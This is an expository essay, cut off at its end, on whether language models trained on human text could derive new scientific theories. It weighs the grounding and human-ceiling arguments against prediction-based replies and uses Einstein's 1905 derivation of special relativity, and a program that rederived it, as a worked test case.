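# Whether deriving new scientific theories requires grounded understanding

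## The argument and its terms

Large language models are computer programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing, most of it by people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), linguistics and cognitive science disagree about whether such a program could produce a new scientific theory. Some hold that a system that learns from human writing can only reproduce what people have already worked out, and that going further requires contact with the world the writing describes. Others hold that a system cannot predict the writing well without learning much about that world. One proposed way to test this, called the Einstein test, is to give an AI system only the knowledge available before a historical discovery, such as the physics published before 1905, and ask it to make the discovery.

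### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds the network the beginning of a passage, and has it give a probability for every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the values so that the network would give the token that did come next a somewhat higher probability. This lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 if that probability was 1 per cent and 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the procedure next-token training and the whole stage pre-training.

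Most current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, described the usual procedure in a podcast interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The network receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, and gets a grade at the end, which the training program then applies to every step. The grade may come from people, from a second network that has learned to imitate their judgements, or from a verifier, which is a program, an experiment or a set of rules that can check whether an answer is right. A proof checker, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it can grade a proof that nobody has found before.

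### The argument in steps

The case against discovery by language models runs as follows.

1. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote.
2. That text holds only what people knew.
3. A system that learns only to predict a text cannot give better answers than the people who wrote it, unless its training also gives it a world model that reaches past the text.
4. Therefore the best output of a language model is human-level, unless its training gives it such a world model.

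A world model is an internal representation of a system's state and how that state changes, which the learner can use to answer questions it did not see in training. A child has a world model in this sense if she can predict what will happen when she lets go of a cup she has never dropped. The limit in the argument's conclusion is the human ceiling. A new theory is something nobody knew, so a model under this ceiling could not derive one.

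Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* states the argument in everyday terms, saying that language models cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen and can at best repeat or combine researchers' predictions. The article quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines an AI in ancient Greece that has taken in all human knowledge. When asked how to land on the moon, the AI replies that the moon is a god.

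Greek writing, however, contained more than one view of the moon. Anaxagoras taught that it was an earthy body, and Aristarchus worked out a geometrical method for its size and distance. A system that had read everything would have had the competing doctrines and some of the evidence for choosing between them. The premise that text holds only what people knew is ambiguous, because text also holds whatever follows from its authors' statements and records, whether or not anyone has drawn the conclusion. Euclid's axioms fit on one page, yet they imply theorems that took mathematicians many centuries to find. Likewise, a table of measurements can contradict a theory whose author never saw the table.

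"Human-level" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the average author, the best author, or all authors together, and nobody has read everything they all wrote. A model that combined two published results into a third would exceed any individual author, but might still count as human-level if the standard is all authors together.

### Training distribution, extrapolation and inductive bias

The argument depends heavily on how a learner handles cases that differ from its examples. A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples it learned from. For example, a network might learn addition from 400,000 of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, counting each order separately. One of the remaining sums would test interpolation, which means answering a new case inside the range of the examples. The sum 48,291 + 77,604 would test extrapolation, which means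 giving correct answers for cases outside that range.

More than one rule fits the 400,000 examples perfectly. The network could have stored them in a table, in which case it would fail on any sum it has not seen. It could have learned to add and carry across exactly three columns, in which case it would get every three-digit sum right but fail at five digits. Or it could have learned to add and carry across any number of columns. The examples fit the three-column and general procedures equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is the kind of rule a learning system tends to settle on when the data allow several, and it is affected by the system's design, size and training method. A perfect score on new cases inside the training range is therefore weak evidence about cases outside it. Physicists face the same difficulty when two theories agree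 on every measurement made so far.

### Three separate claims

People who make the argument often conflate three claims. The first, the human ceiling, is that a model trained on human text cannot exceed what the people who wrote that text knew or could do. The second is that a discoverer needs an internal world model to derive a new theory. The third is that a world model can come only from the senses or from action.

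A person may accept one of these claims and reject another, so evidence on one settles little about the others. Someone who accepts the need for a world model may still think that text can supply one. Someone who accepts that pure text prediction has a ceiling may think that a proof checker is enough to get past it in mathematics, without a camera or robot arm. A model that outdid everyone whose writing it was trained on at some task would refute the human ceiling for that task, but it might have done so by sheer volume of calculation. An observer would still have to look inside it to find out whether it had a world model.

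The word "grounding" most often blurs the distinction. It means a connection between a system's symbols and something other than symbols, and writers use it for three kinds of connection. Sensory grounding connects the word "ice" to how cold, slippery, transparent things look and feel. Grounding through action comes from doing something and observing the result, as when a robot pushes a block and the block tips over. Grounding through feedback comes from a verifier that checks the system's output against the thing it describes. For example, a chemist's assay grades a proposed compound, and a compiler rejects a faulty program. This third kind doesn't require a body. In mathematics the verifier is itself a program that handles symbols, but it still provides grounding because the statements are about a formal system and the verifier applies that system's rules.

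### The case for the argument

The psychologist Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, rather than to the people who read its output. He compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. This is hard but perhaps possible for an adult who knows another language, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts using their own languages and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone learning Chinese this way as a first language, and he held that a purely symbolic system is in that position.

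Harnad proposed a sensory solution. A learner first forms internal copies of what objects project onto its senses, then forms detectors for the features that members of a category share, and attaches names to those categories. It can then build further symbols from descriptions, so a learner that can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "A zebra is a horse that has stripes". Only the elementary symbols therefore need direct sensory grounding, and a learner could in principle acquire the vocabulary of an advanced theory by description. Harnad was also criticising the symbolic AI of his day, which worked by explicit rules. He did not regard neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as a possible mechanism for connecting names to sensory input. A language model is a neural network whose only input is symbols, a combination his paper did not directly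 address.

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to convey with it. They define understanding an expression as recovering i from e. A language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings, is trained on expressions without the intents. They conclude that it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text.

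Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus, O, who taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. Two English speakers, A and B, exchange messages over it. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, O can only send back a phrase that B used on similar-looking occasions, and A interprets it as a meaningful reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has never linked the word "stick" to any object and cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the same emergency as a prompt, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

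Language models no longer typically fail as GPT-2 did, but the two linguists anticipated better performance. They argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. The addition example shows an alternative to memorising, since a general procedure gives right answers to infinitely many sums without storing any of them. Whether text prediction leads a network to such procedures for "rope" and "stick" depends on the network's inductive bias and on how much of the world's structure the text preserves, and a definition of meaning cannot settle either point.

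Bender and Koller also place limits on their thesis that later discussion has tended to omit. They exempt systems whose training data link text to something else, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They grant that public Java code contains unit tests, short pieces of code that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial grounding. Reinforcement learning with a verifier is outside the thesis, which concerns meaning and pre-training and does not address the best output that a mixed system could reach.

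*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the clearest defence of the human ceiling. Silver and Sutton, both specialists in reinforcement learning, write that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects, since new theorems and breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. They argue that human grading imposes another ceiling. If an expert judges a proposed experiment before anyone has run it, the system cannot learn to prefer experiments that the expert undervalues. They propose using a grounded reward instead, a signal from the environment itself, such as the measured strength of a material or level of carbon dioxide.

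They support this with examples from the history of thought. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without a similar loop, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

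The history shows that somebody had to observe the world, but not that the theorist had to. Theorists commonly work from other people's published measurements, and a language model receives those measurements in the same written form. The passage is more persuasive about testing a theory than about formulating one. A fixed body of text doesn't contain results that nobody has measured yet, so a system restricted to it could propose a theory but could not check its new predictions.

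Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that needs no sensory input. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proving system. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies new to human players. These examples support the conclusion that a system can go beyond its human data when it has an exact verifier that takes little compute to run. Silver has since founded a company on a stricter version of the idea. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company trains by reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor in the company, and its page is better evidence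 of the company's plan than of any result.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, makes the strongest demand for contact with the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and that he considers language models a dead end. He repeated this judgement at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, calling language models very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings and is meant to understand how the physical world works and predict how it will change.

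LeCun supports the position by comparing amounts of data, according to *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report from Kiến Thức. A large language model may train on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in visual data at about 2 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. The report gives the child's total as nearly 100 terabytes, though multiplying its figures gives about 115. Either total is more than a leading model gets from a large part of the written record.

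The number of bytes a child receives is a poor measure of how much the child can learn from them, since most of what a child sees in one second repeats what it saw in the second before. People blind from birth receive almost none of the visual data and still learn how objects behave through touch and movement. The comparison therefore supports a need for some contact with the world more than a need for vision in particular. It also concerns ordinary physical competence, such as a toddler's ability to avoid walking off a step, and does not show whether a new theory in physics depends on that competence.

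### Two replies from the nature of prediction

Sutskever disputed the inference that a system trained to predict text can only imitate. In March 2023 Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever answered that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He gave a fuller version that month to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said there that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that compresses the text well enough has to represent the process that produced it, including people, their motives and their situations. His example was a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit, where a reader has to have followed the clues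 to predict the next word.

He could also point to an experiment from some years earlier, in which researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found a single unit in the network that tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had labelled the reviews or asked for such a unit. It arose because a review's sentiment helps to predict its next characters.

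The experiment shows that text prediction can produce an internal representation of something behind the text. It is less certain how general this result is. Bender and Koller cite tests in which BERT, a 2018 language model, seemed to follow arguments but did no better than chance once the testers removed certain verbal cues. A network may meet its training objective with such cues wherever they are good enough, so a better prediction score alone does not show whether the network has learned the cues or a representation of what is behind the text.

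Bender and Koller also describe text as a projection, in their case of communicative intents, and call it hopeless to reconstruct those intents from the text alone. The disagreement is about how much can be recovered from a projection. One round shadow could come from a ball, a coin or a cylinder seen end-on, but shadows from many directions rule out most candidates. Human writing covers arithmetic from many angles and balancing on a bicycle from few, so the answer probably varies by subject.

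To get past the human ceiling, Sutskever suggested asking a sufficiently capable network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. No such person need exist, because the network could extrapolate from ordinary people. He claimed this would work only "to a pretty decent degree", not indefinitely. This is a conjecture, and his later remarks are a reason not to take it for granted. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who has practised competition problems for 10,000 hours but carries little of it over to other work.

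The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued instead from the difficulty of the task. Suppose that a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A system that reads the page from left to right reaches 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict what follows. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody has a practical way to factorise the product. Predicting a text can therefore require far more ability than writing it, and a network that matched the people who wrote its training text in every respect would still have room to reduce its loss.

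Another of his examples concerns scientific papers. Researchers write a results section by copying down what their instruments showed. A reader who wants to predict those numbers before seeing them needs a correct theory of the experiment, which the researchers may not have. If old physics papers contain measurements that the accepted theory gets wrong, a network with a better theory would predict those passages better, so next-token training would reward a theory that none of the researchers held.

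However, the reward could be very small, because a handful of anomalous figures makes up a negligible part of the loss on a library. A network may gain more from learning spelling and style, or may memorise the figures. Yudkowsky notes that no GPT will factorise large products. Because the task has no upper limit, training does not stop favouring improvement at human level, but this does not determine how far a particular network gets. Several readers made this point in the essay's comments. They accepted that human text imposes no ceiling but rejected his further statement that the training task is harder than being a human, arguing that the task of being a human has no fixed upper limit either.

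What a network writes also doesn't show everything it has learned. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to reproduce his mistakes. The audience hears those mistakes, even though she may be less error-prone than he is. Similarly, training to predict text rewards a network for continuing a 1904 physics paper as a physicist of 1904 would, even if the network could do better. Asking for the response of Sutskever's imagined wise person is one way to draw out more of what the network has learned. Reinforcement learning with a verifier is another, because it rewards correct answers rather than likely ones.

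*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extends the objection to the way people describe these systems. It argues that a human brain predicts its next sense data at the same level that an AI predicts tokens, yet nobody concludes that people only predict. The comparison shows that a training task doesn't establish the limits of the trained system, but it doesn't show what is inside a given model.

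A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay remarked that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data, human feedback and other kinds of training to text prediction. This is largely right for commercial models, and a discovery by one of them would be weak evidence about what prediction alone can do. The original argument still applies to models trained only on human text, including the few whose training text contains nothing later than a chosen year.

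## Special relativity in 1905: what physicists had written and what Einstein added

Albert Einstein, then an examiner at the Swiss patent office in Bern, set out the special theory of relativity in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (1905). The theory relates the measurements of observers who move at constant velocity relative to one another. The journal *Annalen der Physik* received the paper on 30 June and published it on 26 September. In the Einstein test, a machine usually has to repeat this work. Much of the mathematics was already in print, so the difficulty of the test depends on what Einstein added.

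### What was in print

Newton's mechanics has no preferred state of rest. A ball thrown in the cabin of a smoothly moving ship behaves as it would on shore. Physicists converted positions and times between ship and shore with the Galilean transformation, x′ = x − vt and t′ = t, where v is the ship's speed.

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, from the 1860s, seemed to break with this. Its equations allow waves of electric and magnetic force that travel at one speed, c, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and Maxwell identified light with such waves. Physicists took c to be the speed relative to the ether, a medium they thought filled all space. By the Galilean rule, an observer moving through the ether at speed v should measure a speed of c − v for light travelling in the same direction and c + v for light travelling in the opposite direction.

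In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau tested whether moving matter carries the ether along. Light travels through still water at c/n, where n is the refractive index. If water flowing at speed u carried the ether along completely, the light should travel at c/n + u, and if it carried none of the ether, at c/n. Fizeau's measurements fitted a value in between, c/n + u(1 − 1/n²), which Augustin Fresnel had proposed decades earlier. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the earth's own motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and turned the apparatus to see whether the interference pattern shifted, but found no shift of the expected size.

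George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 suggested that bodies contract in the direction of their motion through the ether by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), just enough to hide the effect of that motion. At the earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, this would shorten the earth's diameter by about 6 centimetres.

Lorentz then developed a more general explanation. The historian of science Norton (2004) explains in *Einstein's Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics Prior to 1905* that in 1895 Lorentz found a way to turn a solution of Maxwell's equations for a system at rest in the ether into one for the same system in motion. The method replaced the time t with t − vx/c², which Lorentz called "local time" because it depends on the place x. It was accurate when terms as small as v²/c² could be ignored, and it yielded Fizeau's result in a few lines. In 1904 Lorentz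 published the exact transformations of space and time for any speed below c.

Henri Poincaré argued in 1898 that nobody perceives directly whether two distant events are simultaneous, and that astronomers assume a constant speed of light when they assign times to them. In 1900 he interpreted Lorentz's local time as the time clocks would show if observers set them by exchanging light signals without knowing that they were moving through the ether. In 1904 he listed a principle of relativity among the general principles of physics and speculated about a new mechanics in which nothing could go faster than light.

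By the end of 1904, physicists had published the equations, the principle and a procedure with clocks that gave local time a physical meaning. Einstein had not read all of this work. In a 1955 letter, quoted in the editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in his collected papers, he said that in 1905 he knew Lorentz's work of 1895 but not the later work. A machine trained on everything published by the end of 1904 would therefore start with more of this work than Einstein had read.

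### From two postulates to the Lorentz transformation

Einstein started from two postulates. The principle of relativity holds that the laws of physics are the same for any two observers in uniform motion relative to each other. The light postulate holds that light in empty space travels at c whatever the motion of its source. In an appendix to his later popular book *Relativity*, Einstein gave a short derivation that needs only school algebra. The argument can run as follows.

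Someone on a station platform records an event at position x and time t. Someone on a train moving at speed v records the same event at x′ and t′, and both count from the moment when the train's origin passes the platform's. No place or moment is special, and a body free of forces moves uniformly for both observers, so x′ and t′ must be linear in x and t. The train's origin, x′ = 0, is at x = vt on the platform. This leaves

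x′ = a(x − vt)

t′ = dx + ft

with three unknown numbers a, d and f, which may depend on v. The Galilean transformation is the case a = 1, d = 0, f = 1.

A flash of light sent forwards obeys x = ct on the platform, and the two postulates together imply that it obeys x′ = ct′ on the train. Substituting gives a(c − v) = c(dc + f). A flash sent backwards obeys x = −ct and x′ = −ct′, which gives a(c + v) = c(f − dc). Adding the two conditions yields f = a, and subtracting them yields d = −av/c².

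If everyone shares one time, then d = 0 and f = 1. The first flash then gives a = c/(c − v) and the second gives a = c/(c + v), which are equal only if the train is standing still. The two postulates therefore contradict each other as long as time is universal. The contradiction disappears once d can differ from zero, which is why Einstein called the postulates "only apparently irreconcilable".

The number a remains. Seen from the train, the platform moves at −v, so by the principle of relativity the reverse equations must have the same form with the sign of v changed: x = a(x′ + vt′). Space has no preferred direction, so a is the same for v and −v. Inserting the expressions for x′ and t′ gives x = a²(1 − v²/c²)x, hence a = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), a quantity that physicists write as γ. The result is the Lorentz transformation:

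x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Distances at right angles to the motion stay the same.

The term vx/c² expresses the relativity of simultaneity. Suppose two events a distance L apart along the track happen at the same time, as measured from the platform. Measured from the train, their times differ by γvL/c², and the event further forward comes first. If the train moves at 0.6c, γ is 1.25, and the times of two such events 300,000 kilometres apart differ by three quarters of a second. For an ordinary train 300 metres long, moving at 30 metres a second, the difference from end to end is about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, too small for anyone to have noticed.

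In 1905 Einstein reached this conclusion before he derived the transformation. He defined two distant clocks as synchronous if light takes as long to go from the first to the second as to come back. He then imagined a moving rod with a clock at each end, both set to match the platform's clocks. By those clocks, light takes longer to reach the front end than to return to the back end, because the front end moves away from the light and the back end moves toward it. For observers on the rod, light must travel at c both ways, so they judge that the two clocks are not synchronized.

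### Adding velocities

If something moves along the train at speed w, so that x′ = wt′, the reverse equations give its position and time on the platform. Dividing one by the other gives its speed there:

V = (v + w)/(1 + vw/c²)

For v = w = 0.01c, the Newtonian sum is 0.02c. The denominator is 1.0001, so the relativistic result is 0.019998c, which is smaller by one part in ten thousand, or about 0.6 kilometres a second out of 6,000. For v = w = 0.5c, the Newtonian sum is c, while the relativistic result is c/1.25, or 0.8c. If either speed is c, the relativistic result is c.

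Everyday mechanics offered almost no evidence for choosing between these rules. Even at the earth's orbital speed, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, the correction is one part in a hundred million. A learner trained only on such speeds would find the two rules as hard to tell apart as the two procedures for adding three-digit numbers.

Optics was different, because one of the velocities to be combined was already close to c. With w = c/n for light in water and v = u for the water's own speed, the rule gives

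V = (c/n + u)/(1 + u/nc) ≈ c/n + u(1 − 1/n²)

where the approximation drops terms in u². This is the value that Fizeau measured. For water n is about 1.33, so the drag factor 1 − 1/n² is about 0.43, and water flowing at 7 metres a second speeds light up by about 3.

Einstein published the addition rule in 1905 without pointing out that it explained Fizeau's experiment, which he knew well. Max Laue showed this in 1907, and Weinstein (2012), in *Albert Einstein and the Fizeau 1851 Water Tube Experiment*, calls his derivation mathematically equivalent to Lorentz's of 1895. Norton notes that Einstein thanked Laue in 1907 for drawing it to his attention. So for two years Einstein had missed a major experimental confirmation that followed from his paper by a line of algebra.

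### What Einstein changed

Einstein's derivation ends with the equations that Lorentz had published in 1904, but Lorentz interpreted them differently. For him, t was the true time, the time of the ether, and t′ was an auxiliary quantity that made calculations easier. He thought that moving bodies contracted because their motion through the ether altered the forces between their molecules, and that experiments failed to detect the ether because several such effects cancelled.

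Einstein treated t′ as time in the same sense as t. In a 1907 review he wrote that one needed only to realise that Lorentz's local time "can simply be defined as 'time'". Neither of two observers in relative motion is really at rest, so each finds the other's measuring rods short and the other's clocks slow. The contraction then follows from how lengths and times are measured and needs no theory of molecular forces. The ether plays no part in any law, and Einstein's 1905 paper called it superfluous.

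This was a large change in physics, but it altered none of the predictions that Lorentz's completed theory made about rods, clocks and light, so no measurement available then could have decided between the two readings. Norton observes that Lorentz never came to regard Einstein's reading as the correct one, although he understood it perfectly well. Poincaré, who had interpreted local time through clocks, also continued to distinguish true time from apparent time. The reasons to prefer Einstein's reading were that it needed fewer assumptions and that it extended to laws nobody had yet found. Physicists could require every new theory of any force to keep its form under the Lorentz transformation.

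The Einstein test is therefore harder to grade than it looks. A machine given the literature up to 1904 could copy the Lorentz transformation from Lorentz. To match Einstein's contribution, it would have to do something more, such as derive the equations from two principles and treat the times they give for different observers as equally valid. A grader would have to judge how the machine explains the equations rather than the equations themselves.

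### The route Einstein took

Historians have little evidence about how Einstein arrived at special relativity. Martinez (2009), in *Publications in the History of Science and Math*, reports that no rough drafts survive and that there is no general consensus on the theory's origins. Einstein made most of his comments about those origins decades later.

Einstein's most consistent recollection concerns a magnet and a coil of wire, the case that opens the 1905 paper. The same current flows whether the magnet moves towards the coil or the coil moves towards the magnet at the same relative speed. Yet Maxwell's theory, as physicists then read it, explained the two cases differently. A moving magnet created an electric field that pushed the charges round the wire, while a magnet at rest created no such field and acted directly on the charges moving with the coil. He wrote in 1920 that he found it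 "unbearable" that these should be two different cases. He concluded that whether an electric field is present depends on the observer's motion, and that the principle of relativity must hold in electrodynamics too.

This complaint was about the theory's explanation, since the theory predicted the current correctly. It also pointed less clearly towards the final theory than it seems to now. Norton explored what someone could do with it while keeping the Galilean transformation, and found that Maxwell's theory splits into two parts that need different rules for converting the fields. August Föppl, whose textbook may have been Einstein's source for the magnet example, had given a counterexample. Two charges at rest in the ether exert only an electric force on each other, but if they move through it side by side, they also exert a magnetic one. A physicist guided by that case would have concluded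 that motion through the ether was real.

Einstein also recalled imagining, at sixteen, that he was running after a beam of light. At speed c he should have seen a light wave standing still in space, but no such thing seemed to exist. Norton points out that this thought experiment, which popular accounts often present as the origin of the theory, fails as an argument against the ether. A believer in the ether can reply that such a wave is possible and that nobody has seen one because the earth moves far too slowly.

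Norton thinks the thought experiment mattered more later, as an argument against emission theories, which Einstein considered for years. In an emission theory, light leaves its source at c relative to that source, as a bullet leaves a gun. Such a theory satisfies the principle of relativity without changing the concept of time. But it allows frozen light whenever a source recedes fast enough, and the well-tested laws of static electric and magnetic fields contain nothing like it. Also, if light has no properties beyond intensity, colour and polarisation, a frozen wave and a passing wave look identical in a snapshot, so field equations that compute the next moment from the present one could not determine which wave should move. On this reading, Einstein's boyhood image became useful once he knew enough electrodynamics to work out what followed from it.

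Historians dispute the part that experiments played. Holton (1969), in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment*, questioned the textbook story that Michelson and Morley's failure to find the ether led Einstein to relativity. According to the editors' introduction to *Einstein's Lecture at Kyoto University*, Holton found the documentary evidence meagre and at best indirect, but did not discuss the Kyoto lecture of 1922, which other historians later brought into the debate. Einstein's own statements conflict. He told the physicist Robert Shankland in the early 1950s that he had learned of the experiment only after 1905, but wrote in 1952 that he had known of it earlier through Lorentz's book. The 1905 paper mentions "unsuccessful attempts" to detect the earth's motion but names no experimenter. Norton adds that the Michelson-Morley result may have mattered little to Einstein because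 emission theories also predict it, so it could not help someone who already believed in the principle of relativity choose between those theories and a constant speed of light.

Einstein did name two older results as influences, Fizeau's and stellar aberration. Aberration is the slight tilt that astronomers must give their telescopes because the earth is moving. Norton offers a conjecture about why these two results mattered. For one observer, a flat wave from a star overhead reaches every point of a horizontal line at the same moment. For a second observer moving along the line at speed u, aberration means that the wave arrives at a slant of u/c, so it reaches different points at different times. If both descriptions are equally valid, the observers disagree about which arrivals are simultaneous, and the discrepancy at distance x is ux/c². That is Lorentz's local time, derived from an observation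 that astronomers had made in the eighteenth century. Norton also reports a simpler possibility, suggested to him by the historian Michel Janssen, that Einstein was only recalling how the two results had once counted as evidence against an ether dragged along by matter.

Even so, Einstein could not use the term vx/c² until he was willing to call the result a time. He credited reading the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach with helping him take that step. In *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity* (2004), Norton argues that Einstein took from them the general view that concepts representing physical things must be grounded in experience, and that any part of a concept that goes beyond experience is arbitrary. Absolute simultaneity was such a part, so Einstein was free to replace it with a definition. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) contrasts this with the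 historian John Stachel's view that Einstein got from Hume the idea that space and time consist of relations between things.

Advocates of grounding can claim some support from Norton's account, because the critical step was to ask what experience gives the word "simultaneous" its meaning. For that, Einstein needed a test for using the word, and he got the idea from books. He took this step without ever having seen two clocks disagree because of their motion.

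The historian Peter Galison gives more weight to Einstein's physical surroundings in *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003). Railways and telegraph companies were then synchronising clocks by electrical signals, inventors sent the Bern office patent applications for such systems, and Poincaré worked for the French longitude bureau, which used telegraphed time to make maps. Galison argues that synchronisation was a practical technique as well as an abstract problem. Norton doubts that it had much to do with the discovery. Einstein's recollections of his thinking before 1905 concern light as a wave, and he may have turned to clocks only in the last five or six weeks, perhaps to make the result convincing. On his page on the *history of special relativity*, Norton writes that no study of clocks could properly have led to the theory before Maxwell's electrodynamics existed, and that little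 could have stopped something like it from emerging afterwards. Galison may still be right about how Einstein came to think of clocks, but Norton is more convincing about what the theory required, since people had synchronised clocks for decades without any reason to doubt universal time.

None of these accounts treats the discovery as a flash of insight that resists analysis. *Einstein's Discovery of Special Relativity*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, agrees with Holton that experiments had little influence on Einstein but denies that he must therefore have relied on private intuition. His reasons could have been non-empirical and still open to public discussion, as the asymmetry of the magnet and the trouble with emission theories are. Norton also warns against crediting Einstein with foresight. The same stubbornness kept him working for over three decades on a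 unified field theory that did not succeed, and anyone who makes guesses would seem to have foresight if only the successful ones were counted.

### A program that derived the transformation

If the reasons were open to discussion, a machine might follow them. In *Symmetry as Bias*, Michael Lowry, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, described a program called Erlanger that followed them part of the way. He wrote it in an early version of the mathematical software Mathematica and treated the discovery of special relativity as a machine learning problem. A learner needs a strong inductive bias to settle on a theory in reasonable time, but a strong bias may exclude the correct theory. Lowry's solution was a learner that can detect when its bias conflicts with the facts and compute a better one.

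In physics, he argued, the bias is a symmetry, a set of transformations that leave the laws unchanged. Newton's mechanics is symmetric under the Galilean transformations. The program Erlanger first checked whether this symmetry was compatible with a constant speed of light. It substituted x = x′ + vt′ and t = t′ into the law x² = c²t² and tested whether a light pulse with x′ = ct′ satisfied the resulting equation. This would require (c + v)² = c², which is false for any forward speed v, so Erlanger reported a conflict.

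Erlanger then derived a new symmetry. Lowry gave it the linear equations with the three unknowns a, d and f, and the equations of one light pulse going forwards and one going backwards. Lowry also specified that v is smaller than c, that c is not zero, and that reversing a transformation means changing the sign of v. Erlanger solved the two light conditions for a and d in terms of f, then found f by requiring that the transformation followed by its reverse leave everything unchanged. The output was the Lorentz transformation in an unusual algebraic form.

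A second algorithm revised the old physics to fit. To add velocities, it moved to a frame in which the first velocity is zero, where Newton's sum is certainly correct, applied the sum there and transformed the answer back, which gave Einstein's formula. Lowry only partly automated the derivation for the laws of force, running it interactively. He noted that this part leaves a choice open, because one can keep Newton's form of the law and change the definition of mass, or do something else. Einstein recognised in 1905 that he was making a choice, and obtained one mass for forces along the direction of motion and another for forces perpendicular to it, a distinction physicists later abandoned.

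Erlanger is good evidence that deriving the theory algebraically from its postulates requires no understanding of light or clocks. It is much weaker evidence about discovery, because Lowry's inputs contained the answers to questions that had occupied Einstein for years. The equation t = dx′ + ft′ already allowed time to depend on place. Lowry justified this form by saying, correctly, that it covers every transformation under which free bodies still move uniformly, but physicists before Einstein would have assumed that d was zero. Lowry also entered the constant speed of light as an observed fact that mechanics had to accommodate, but in 1905 no direct measurement showed that light from a moving source travels at c. Willem de Sitter's argument from double stars, which Einstein later thought sufficient, came in 1913. Einstein had to weigh a constant c against an emission theory, which would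 have left mechanics alone and revised electrodynamics. Lowry's inputs had already settled that choice. The program also follows the derivation in Einstein's popular book, which he wrote when he already knew the result.

### Deduction, reinterpretation and data

Deduction from the postulates and the linear form gives the rest of the theory, including the relativity of simultaneity, the addition rule and Fizeau's factor. Lowry's program and a patient schoolchild can both do it. Choosing the postulates is abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. The surprising fact here was that electrical and optical experiments kept failing to reveal motion through the ether. The literature of 1904 narrowed the choice considerably, since it contained the principle of relativity by name and a theory in which light has a constant speed in the ether, but nobody in it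 was willing to assert both without reserve.

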